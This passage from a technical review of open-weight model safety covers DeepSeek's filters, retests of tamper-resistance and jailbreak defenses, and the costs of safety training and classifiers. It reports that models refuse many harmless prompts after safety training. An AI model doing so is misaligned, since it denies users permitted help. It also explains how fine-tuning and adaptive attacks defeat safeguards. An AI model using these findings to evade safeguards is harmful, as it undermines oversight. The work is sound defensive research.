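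DeepSeek's own service also has a filter, which first compares each user's question with a list of risky keywords. If there is a match, the service sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt setting out eleven safety standards, then uses V3's verdict to decide whether to withdraw the exchange. With the filter on, the share of unsafe answers to jailbroken questions fell from 85.9% to 4.3%, and the service rejected 87.3% of those questions. For risky questions without a jailbreak, the rejection rate rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. The report includes the review prompt, and Guo and colleagues recommend that other companies serving R1 build a similar filter.

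In their summary, Guo and colleagues call R1's safety without the filter "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for the plain questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time. Under jailbreaks, GPT-4o's rate was 30.4%, far below R1's 85.9%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because the results for other companies' models reflect any filters those companies run. But R1's unfiltered rate is the relevant one for people who download the model, since they get it without a filter.

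DeepSeek also released six smaller models under the name "DeepSeek-R1", made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples. DeepSeek describes only this fine-tuning for them, without the reinforcement learning stage that used the safety reward model. A single entry for the R1 family would therefore wrongly imply that the smaller models directly received that safety training.

A year later, DeepSeek documented less about safety. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. Its chapters on pretraining, post-training and evaluation mention no safety training, safety classifier or adversarial training. DeepSeek filtered the pretraining data to remove machine-generated and templated web pages that could lower the model's quality. For post-training, it trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics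 and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce their output. None of the evaluations measures refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. They range from competition mathematics to Chinese business writing and include a survey of 85 DeepSeek staff who use the model for programming.

This could mean that DeepSeek stopped doing safety training, but the report also says that the pipeline "largely mirrored" the one for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a safety stage could have carried over without anyone describing it again. The text alone doesn't show which happened. The same chapters also show how misleading a keyword search can be. They use "capabilities", "security" and "environment" many times, so under the model card study's rules they would count as covering weapons, information security and environmental impact.

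### The record by family

The table below combines the audit's grades with information from DeepSeek's reports and the companion classifiers that the developers have released. "Not mentioned" describes the documents, not necessarily what the developer did. A dash means that Casper and colleagues name no companion classifier for that developer, though they list such classifiers only as examples.

| Release | Safety training or safety-related data | Companion classifier | Tamper-resistant training |
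|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | One to three sentences | Qwen3Guard | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek-R1 | "Safety Reward Model" trained on 106,000 labelled prompts | No separate model; a published "Risk Review Prompt" for use with DeepSeek-V3 | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not mentioned in the chapters on training and evaluation | Not mentioned in those chapters | Not mentioned in those chapters |
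| Gemma 3 (Google) | One to three sentences | ShieldGemma | Not mentioned |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A paragraph on data; refusals taught in post-training | – | Not mentioned; OpenAI used adversarial fine-tuning as a test |
| Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA) | A paragraph | NemoGuard | Not mentioned |
| Granite-3.3 (IBM) | A dedicated section | Granite Guardian | Not mentioned |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | A paragraph | – | Not mentioned |
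| EXAONE-Deep (LG) | No safety-related data curation mentioned | – | Not mentioned |
| LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML) | No safety-related data curation mentioned | – | Not mentioned |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.AI) | No safety-related data curation mentioned | – | Not mentioned |

The last column is blank for every developer, while the first two vary. This fits the expectation that developers adopt what is easy to add, but it fits other explanations equally well. The column would be blank whether the defenses did not work or worked but were too burdensome to adopt.

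The first column probably understates refusal training, because for most families it relies on the audit's grades for data curation, and the audit did not look specifically for refusal training. For example, the audit mentions none for R1, but R1's report describes a safety dataset of at least 100,000 examples.

### How far individual defenses travelled

Companion classifiers have the clearest record of adoption. Alibaba, IBM, NVIDIA, Google and Meta (with Llama Guard) have each released one, which puts these classifiers at the companion tool stage described earlier. Each of these model developers adopted the general idea of screening text with a second model but built its own classifier, so no outside group had to persuade a developer to take up its work. These cases therefore give little reason to expect that a developer would adopt a university group's classifier, even a better one.

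DeepSeek's filter is on by default for customers of DeepSeek's own service. Everyone else gets a recommendation and a prompt to copy, which is closer to the public code stage. The filter required no new model because V3 already existed, and the keyword check means that V3 has to review only some conversations. A defense built from parts the developer already has is much easier to adopt than one that needs its own training run.

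Model developers have adopted academic safety datasets more widely than academic defenses, but often as tests. DeepSeek measured R1 on six public benchmarks, including HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which checks for both over-refusal and unsafe answers. The HarmBench project also produced R2D2, the adversarial training method whose computing needs came up in the previous section, but DeepSeek's account of R1's training contains nothing resembling it. A reader who finds "HarmBench" in the report could easily mistake use of the benchmark for adoption of the defense.

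Using HarmBench's questions as a test influences a developer somewhat, because the developer is expected to explain a bad score. R1 without its filter scored 35 out of 100 on HarmBench, against 67 for V3. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. They may be right, but their report describes no change to the model in response.

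Academic researchers who study tampering simulate fine-tuning attacks both to test models and, in methods such as TAR, to train them. For gpt-oss, OpenAI adopted only the testing, which it described in a separate paper. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model that had come with published results of adversarial fine-tuning done before its release. A developer can use such a test to estimate how much harm a modified model could do, but the test doesn't make the model any harder to modify.

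Circuit breakers have reached at least the stage of public code that outsiders can use. Casper and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues, who did not invent the method, applied it to their own models. As noted earlier, the method kept a filtered model from using hazardous text in its prompt but failed under tampering. The release documents for the ten model families in the audit do not mention circuit breakers, latent adversarial training or TAR. Judging by these documents, none of the three has reached the released weights of a widely used model.

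Training-data filtering is the only defense in this group documented as reaching widely used weights, those of gpt-oss. It is unclear how many other models belong in the same category. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing the filtering used, and without those figures readers cannot tell a serious filter from a token one.

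### Whether red-teaming counts as adversarial training

Nothing in DeepSeek's accounts of R1 and V4 fits the statement, cited earlier from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that nearly all state-of-the-art models receive adversarial training. The sources probably disagree largely because they define the term differently. Developers commonly red-team their models, which means that testers attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. If the developer then trains the model again on the successful attacks, paired with refusals, whether this counts as adversarial training depends on how strictly one uses the term.

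The formal version runs a new search before every update to the weights, whereas a red-team loop searches far less often. In a training run of 1,000 updates, testers who attack the model after every 250 make four searches instead of 1,000. After the first update following each search, the model is training on attacks chosen for a slightly different version of it. But human testers can invent kinds of attack that no automated search over word substitutions would reach. A developer can adopt the idea behind both procedures without using any published method.

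A workable rule is to count a case as adversarial training only when the document describes attacks made against the model during its training and then used to update that same model. A fixed collection of old jailbreaks does not qualify, however large. R1's safety reward model does not qualify either, because Guo and colleagues describe labelled answers and no search for attacks. R1's test results also suggest that it was not adversarially trained, since a failure rate of 85.9% would be very odd if DeepSeek had trained the model on jailbreaks like the 2,232 templates in its own test.

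A model can also acquire safety behaviour that its developer never decided to add. Many developers train on text written by other companies' models, and some of that text contains refusals. Chae and colleagues call this the hidden heritage problem, because people who download a model cannot tell whether its way of refusing comes from its developer or from a model further upstream. A model family might therefore refuse harmful requests quite reliably even though its developer did little safety training and reported none.

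Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would clear up some of this. It has separate entries for safety-specific tuning, feedback from red-teaming, and filters added afterwards. Developers would also report which upstream models supplied training data or feedback, how often jailbreaks succeeded, and how much computing it took to strip out the safeguards. A completed card could establish that a developer used a defense, but developers would still be reporting on their own models, so someone else would need to test how well the defense holds up.

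## Independent retests of published defenses

Between them, six research groups have retested about thirty published defenses. None kept out a determined attacker, although several made attacks succeed less often. These results fit the explanation that developers leave such defenses out because they do not work.

### TAR and other defenses against fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR mainly on hazardous knowledge, using WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related subjects. Guessing scores about 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct model scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks. The best competing method averaged 61.3% after attack.

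Tamirisa and colleagues have made their claim more modest. They first posted the paper in August 2024, and an early version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined that version in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In the February 2025 version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps", and their attacks ran for 500 steps by default. They also thank Qi and several of Qi's co-authors for discussions, so the retest may well have prompted the change.

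Qi and colleagues retested TAR using its team's released model and code. They repeated three attacks that the original paper had reported as complete or partial failures, running each five times with different randomness. For all three attacks, the best run brought the biosecurity score back above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The originally reported scores fell within the range of the five runs, so they were single draws from a very wide distribution rather than errors. If an attack works in one run out of five, a tester who tries it once will miss it 80% of the time.

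RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful material into noise, also did worse in an independent retest. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks, the worst runs at two of the three settings left the model about as harmful as one with no defense.

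Neither method seems to have removed the knowledge or behaviour it targeted. TAR's biosecurity score largely recovered even after fine-tuning on text unrelated to biological weapons. Before any tampering, an earlier TAR model scored 25% in the exam's standard format, but above 45% when the testers asked the questions as an ordinary chat and read the full answers. The TAR team fixed this in its second model, but that model responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

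Casper and colleagues report a similar gap across the field. Papers on defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at best. Part of this gap may come from the units, since a step usually processes a batch of examples. The attacks that Qi and colleagues reran used batches of 32 or 64, and at 32 examples a step, 300 steps amount to 9,600 examples, which is within the claimed range. The difference in units doesn't explain the gap for TAR, because its early claim was in steps and the successful attacks lasted 1,000 steps. However, those attacks don't show whether TAR's revised claim holds, because it covers shorter attacks.

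Qi and colleagues tried only fine-tuning, the kind of attack that TAR's developers had in mind. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning on TAR and on SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The stronger attack succeeded on 85% of a set of harmful requests called BeaverTails when the model had no extra defense, 73% with SEAM and 26% with TAR. The scoring favored the attacker, because a request counted as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. TAR's advantage is less certain on HarmBench, where the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test. Also training the models against this attack cut success rates by 10% to 20%.

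TAR's developers never claimed protection against such attacks, so the result does not contradict them. But a developer who releases weights can't restrict users to the attacks a paper considered. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same argument, pointing out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights at all.

### TamperBench

Each of these papers uses its own attacks and measures, which makes the defenses hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same set of tests on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The tests covered nine kinds of tampering. Seven were malicious, and two were fine-tuning on harmless data, to represent accidental damage.

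An automated judge called StrongREJECT scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for compliant, specific and convincing answers. For each pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied readily but had lost most of their ability.

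All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with defenses, including TAR, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Hossain and colleagues used the weights released by each defense's developers, so poor reconstruction can't explain the failures. They also had no obvious reason to want the defenses to fail, since one co-author, Stephen Casper, had helped develop latent adversarial training.

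Only two of the five defended models showed any improvement. The one using CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, held up somewhat better under harmless fine-tuning but no better under malicious attacks. The other, TAR, lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but some of this apparent resistance may be lost ability. The TAR model had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before anyone attacked it. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a less able model would score lower even if it refused nothing.

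Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses from the papers that described them and applied each one to three 8-billion-parameter models. Four of the defenses left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Circuit breakers had already done badly under tampering in the TAR paper. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against the circuit-breaker model 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training and 63.9% for TAR. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but TamperBench's results support the same conclusion.

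TamperBench covers defenses that make a model refuse. It does not test training-data filtering, which has a better record under tampering.

### Jailbreak defenses

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to stop jailbreaks, so prompts are a fairer test of the method than fine-tuning. The method failed that test too, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against it every time on HarmBench.

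Circuit breakers and RPO are the only two of the twelve defenses in that study that mainly target jailbreaks. RPO is a protective prompt that a program has optimized against known attacks, and the attackers beat it 98% of the time. The other ten defenses target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads on a user's behalf. The study is strong evidence that researchers test defenses too gently, but it covers few jailbreak defenses.

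The attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues had advantages that many real attackers lack. The study did not tightly limit their computing power, and the automated attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score, which a host could keep private. But human testers, recruited through a competition with more than 500 participants, succeeded in every case the study evaluated, even with limited feedback.

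*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that some defenses fail against much weaker attackers. They audited six input-side defenses, which alter or screen prompts and leave the model unchanged, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The audit produced 13,800 records from prompts that came mostly from public sources, and nobody had adjusted the prompts to beat a particular defense.

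| Defense | Original claim, or result on a fixed test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign (training against prompt injection) | 2% attack success | 96% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Spotlighting (marks which text the model should treat as data) | As low as 1% when Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed test | Above 95% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| SmoothLLM (compares answers to several altered copies of a prompt) | Below 1% against one automated attack | 15.2% on average, against 13.3% with no defense (Pratap and colleagues) |
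| Erase-and-Check (deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains) | Certified accuracy of 92% and 99% for two versions, if the attack is a short added string | 13.2% on average, against 13.3% with no defense (Pratap and colleagues) |
| Perplexity filter (blocks statistically odd text) | Nearly 90% of strings from one automated attack scored as highly unusual | No detections in 3,000 records (Pratap and colleagues) |
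| Sequential monitor (checks a conversation after each turn) | 93% success on a test of harmful tasks split into parts | Flagged 12% of jailbroken conversations (Pratap and colleagues) |

Several of these retests do not contradict the original claims. SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter were designed to stop attacks that add strange-looking, machine-generated text to a request, but Pratap and colleagues used prompts that read like ordinary language. The perplexity filter's developers had warned that it fails on prompts written by people. A host that chose one of these defenses based on its headline figure would still get almost no protection from the jailbreaks that circulate in public.

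The monitor's result is less clear-cut because the original paper did not specify how the monitor should add up evidence from successive turns, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own rule. Their version flagged 15% of the conversations that had not been jailbroken and a smaller share of those that had.

In the audit, attacks succeeded more often with a defense than without it in 11 of 30 pairings of a model and a defense. Two of the 11 involve the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts and so can't make a model more compliant. Yet the attack success rate for Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the filter in place, so differences of this size may be noise. The largest increase, from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, is less likely to be noise, but a difference that large would arise by chance in about 3% of comparisons, and the audit made 30 comparisons.

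The averages in the table are also limited because four of the six models refused all 100 single-message attacks without any defense, leaving nothing to improve. Results on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, were mixed. One defense halved the attack success rate on Granite, from 56% to 28%, but raised it on Phi-4 from 24% to 36%. Choosing a model with good refusal training made far more difference against these attacks than adding any of the defenses.

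Real attackers can also retry after a failed attempt. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared a fixed set of prompts with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The self-reminder in their results is a note telling the model to behave safely. Their layered defense combines the self-reminder and spotlighting with a final step in which the model reviews its own answer. They proposed this defense themselves, so its figures are not an independent test.

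| Attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defense | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points once the attacker could retry. The 40-point rise was for Qwen with no defense, so the range reflects how much retrying helps any attacker more than how badly the defenses failed. The comparison between defenses is more useful. On Llama, fixed prompts showed no real difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting, so a host relying on that test could easily have picked spotlighting, which failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder when the attacker had ten attempts.

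### Why first evaluations overstate

Fixed tests overstate a defense's robustness partly because developers often build the defense with similar attacks in mind. A model can learn to refuse known examples without becoming harder to fool in new ways. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero reported attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

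Even when researchers run a live attack, they often use a standard program with a small computing budget and don't adapt it to the defense. A better test can be simple. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defense, Bayoumi and colleagues found that fixed prompts succeeded on 11 and the ten-attempt attacker on 48. An attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41, so most of the increase came from trying again. Their eight full attack runs took about 165 hours in total on one consumer graphics card, so most research groups could run similar tests.

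Averaging results across attacks can hide the ones that beat a defense. The early version of TAR's paper averaged results over 28 attackers, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. The most effective type of attack, which beat the defense, accounted for only two of the 28. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's score at 27% and two restore it to 68%. The average is just under 30%, which looks close to guessing, even though either of those two attacks recovers nearly all of the model's original performance. Evaluations of open-weight models should report the worst result, because anyone can download the model and use the most effective attack.

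A defense may also look better on a small model than it would on a large one. Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM on Llama models of three sizes. SEAM lowered the success rate of their stronger attack by 30 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 18 at 3 billion and 12 at 8 billion, compared with the same models without it. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and TAR showed no such decline. The retests have the same weakness as the original papers, because none of the six groups tested a tamper-resistant defense on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues did attack two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters and no added defense, and found them about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

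Many evaluations rely on one automated judge, a model that can miss a successful attack or count a useless answer as one. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. The larger risk is relying on any single measure. The early TAR model appeared to have lost its biology knowledge only because the standard test scored its multiple-choice answers and not what it could write.

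### Whether partial protection is worth having

Supporters of this research can argue that a defense that can be broken is still useful, as locks and passwords are. Qi and colleagues accept that the methods they broke may make attacks harder in some cases, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

The retests give this reply some support. TAR cut one attack's success from 85% to 26%. With ten attempts allowed, the layered defense lowered attack success by 29 percentage points on Qwen and 36 on Llama, more than it did on fixed prompts. If each of the ten attempts had an independent 9.7% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded against Qwen about 64% of the time (1 − 0.903¹⁰). The actual rate was 45%, which suggests the defense stops some requests fairly consistently. TamperBench also includes a weaker attack, with at most 64 training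 steps and only 2% harmful data. After some tuning, a defense called Booster lowered the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under this attack. Under the full-strength attack, no version of Booster scored below 0.82.

Making fine-tuning more expensive may not protect an open-weight model much. Fine-tuning is cheap to begin with, and once one person uploads an uncensored copy, everyone else can simply download it. A defense that deters 95 out of 100 would-be attackers still leaves five who could each publish a copy.

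Partial protection makes more sense where this copying problem doesn't arise. A company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on customer records isn't trying to defeat the defense, so even modest resistance could help. After harmless fine-tuning, for example, a model defended with CRL had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Partial protection can also help a company that hosts a model, because it can close the account of someone who keeps trying to break the defense.

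Settling this would require measurements that these studies mostly don't make. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows how much resistance to expect, even though the safe can still be opened. The equivalent for a model would be the time, money and skill needed to produce a working harmful version, including failed attempts, with and without the defense. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and always works on the undefended model, but works only one time in five on the defended one. The average cost then rises from $20 to $100. A developer needs to know the cost of each attempt, as well as the success rate, to judge how much protection the defense provides.

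Testers would also need to measure how capable the tampered model still is, and how many people would give up if tampering took more resources. If an equally capable model without the defense is free to download, even a large increase in the resources needed would stop very few people.

Weakness under attack therefore only partly explains why developers rarely adopt these defenses. Given the retests, developers have good reason to doubt any claim that a model is tamper-proof or immune to jailbreaks. But brief fine-tuning also removes ordinary refusal training, and major developers use it anyway, presumably because it requires few resources and works on most users. TAR requires far more resources and would have to offer enough extra resistance to justify them, but the retests have found only a small and uncertain amount.

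## Costs in capability, refusals and computing

Weak protection would matter less to developers if these defenses had no drawbacks, but a defense can make a model less capable, make it refuse legitimate requests, require extra computing for training, or slow down every answer. Few studies measure all four effects. Outside refusal training, most measurements come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

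### Lost capability from refusal training

Refusal training takes little computing, but it can do a lot of damage when done carelessly. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model already trained to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every refusal follows the same short passage of reasoning. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning score below is the average of AIME24 and MATH500 (mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

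| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight H200 chips.

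These losses are probably larger than a major developer would see or accept. Huang and colleagues ran safety training as a separate final stage and included no mathematics or science data to preserve those skills. DeepSeek, by contrast, mixed safety prompts with general ones in the final stage of R1's training.

The choice of safety data also strongly affects how much reasoning ability a model loses. Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by only 1 point, and guessed that this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own output. Fine-tuning on the rewritten examples instead of the originals raised average reasoning accuracy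 by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, R1-ACT. The further the safety data was from the model's usual output, the more reasoning ability the model lost.

Another approach changes the training updates instead of the data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, calculate two directions in which to adjust the weights at each step: s, which improves safety, and r, which improves reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

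s′ = s − (s·r ÷ ‖r‖²) × r

If r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 1), their dot product is −1, so s′ is (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). The corrected update still improves safety but no longer worsens reasoning. Strictly, this holds only for very small steps, and the errors from larger ones can add up over a training run.

Sun and colleagues compared their method, SAVeR², with others on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. On a model with 14 billion parameters, an earlier method called STAR-1 lowered the average score from 73.4 to 68.7, while SAVeR² raised it slightly to 73.8. On a 7-billion-parameter model, SAVeR² lowered the average from 65.5 to 64.8. Neither SAVeR² change means much, because one of the five tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, and a single problem shifts the average by about 0.7 points. But the 7-billion-parameter model had a larger loss on LiveCodeBench, a coding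 test, where its score fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, using 1,024 Ascend 910B3 chips for 500 steps. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The loss is small, and this is the only measurement here at the scale of a current large release. But MMLU may not be the best test for detecting losses, since the clearest losses in the smaller models were in mathematics and code.

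*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, and concludes that the methods available at the time reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. The later results suggest that a careful developer can keep the average loss on standard tests very small.

### Over-refusal after refusal training

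A model can keep its test scores but become irritating to use because it refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured these false refusals on three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The safety figures below are averages from two tests, one of harmful requests and one of jailbreaks. All the models appear to be versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. A dash marks a version that is not in the main capability comparison.

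| Safety training | Average capability score | False refusals | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | – | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 61.5 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | – | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR² | 64.8 | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with added harmless prompts | – | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Every method that made the model safe on more than nine in ten harmful prompts also made it refuse at least a fifth of the harmless ones. SafeChain avoided this many false refusals mainly because it had little effect. Adding harmless prompts to the training data halved SAVeR²'s false refusals but lowered its safety by 3 points. Some of the benefit may come from familiarity, because the added prompts came from the same source as one of the three tests.

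SAVeR²'s best results also seem to come from two different models. The safety scores in the capability comparison match those of the version without the added harmless prompts, so the model that kept its reasoning ability apparently also refused nearly half of the harmless prompts.

These percentages overstate what an ordinary user would notice, because the test prompts are deliberately confusing. A model that refuses 35% of them might refuse very few everyday requests. The percentages are more useful for comparing training methods, and for businesses whose customers often ask about medicines, crime or computer security.

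### What classifiers cost to run

A safety classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so its drawbacks are false alarms, delay and the memory needed to hold a second model. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared these drawbacks with the security provided by 13 guardrail setups. Most of the setups are classifiers, and the rest include methods that examine the main model's internal calculations. The researchers used the setups to protect Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked it in nine ways.

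The table shows seven setups that check the prompt or the model's processing of it. The attack success rate is an average over the nine attacks. The last three columns are relative scores, where 1 is the best of the 13 setups and 0 is the worst. Wang and colleagues calculated them on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Delay score | Memory score | False-alarm score |
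|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – | – | – |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| SelfDefend (direct) | 16.0% | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

No guardrail did well on every measure. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, let the fewest attacks succeed but came last in the overall ranking because it was slow and used the most memory. The perplexity filter had the best false-alarm score but let 96% of the attacks through. SelfDefend wrongly flagged 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, Gradient Cuff had the highest false-alarm rate, at 8.3%.

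Prompt Guard, a small Meta classifier with 86 million parameters, came first overall. The ranking weights five measures equally, and three of them are costs, so it favours light guardrails. Prompt Guard stopped every attack of two kinds and almost none of five others. Its average attack success rate looks respectable partly because Llama refused many of the prompts that Prompt Guard missed. A host whose model has weaker refusals would get less from it.

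Checking the prompt is generally faster than checking the answer, because the model has to write the answer first. Wang and colleagues found that some input checks reduced the total time spent processing attacks, since the model doesn't have to answer blocked requests.

Commercial guardrails involve similar tradeoffs. The main comparison, *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), comes entirely from employees of Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and it includes the company's own product. That product took about 0.05 seconds per request and scored well on nearly every test, including a perfect 1.000 on attacks hidden in long prompts, where the next best system scored 0.840. But Enkrypt staff created that test and two of the other four attack tests. Several competitors did better on the two from outside sources. The results for other companies' products are more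 informative, particularly where those products show opposite weaknesses.

Those results are F1 scores, which are hard to interpret as false-alarm rates. If every prompt in a test is harmless and a guardrail passes a share r of them, then

F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

so r = F1 ÷ (2 − F1). Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.112 on a collection of popular prompts that ask a chatbot to play a role. If all of those prompts are harmless, Bedrock passed only about 6% of them, presumably because role-play is also a common jailbreak technique. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety passed nearly all of the same prompts but scored 0.010 on a set of harmful requests called SAGE, which means it caught almost none. On No Robots, a set of ordinary requests, Enkrypt's product scored 0.982, or a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. These products have probably changed since, but the results show that a rate of a few percent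 on ordinary text was not unusual.

The slowest option Kumar and colleagues tested was to have a general-purpose model reason about each request before approving it. This took Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 8 seconds, which is impractical for a chatbot.

Published reports of the delay Llama Guard adds also vary. Wang and colleagues call it negligible, while Xu and colleagues measured 0.82 seconds and Kuamr and colleagues 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. Differences in hardware, version and prompt length could easily explain the gap, so a host would have to measure the delay on its own machines.

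### False alarms at a large host

To scale up the earlier false-alarm example, suppose a host receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 9,990,000 are legitimate. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that hit legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 92% |
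| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 999 | 10% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier blocks about eleven legitimate requests for every harmful one. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lets through about 90,000 more legitimate requests a day, but slightly more than half of all blocks are still mistakes. Most of the classifier's blocks are correct only if its false-alarm rate is below the share of all traffic that it correctly blocks, about 0.09% here.

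The table also makes the classifier look better than it would be in practice, because it holds the catch rate at 90%. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more harmful requests through. If the catch rate fell to 60% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the host would block 6,000 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so 62% of blocks would be mistakes.

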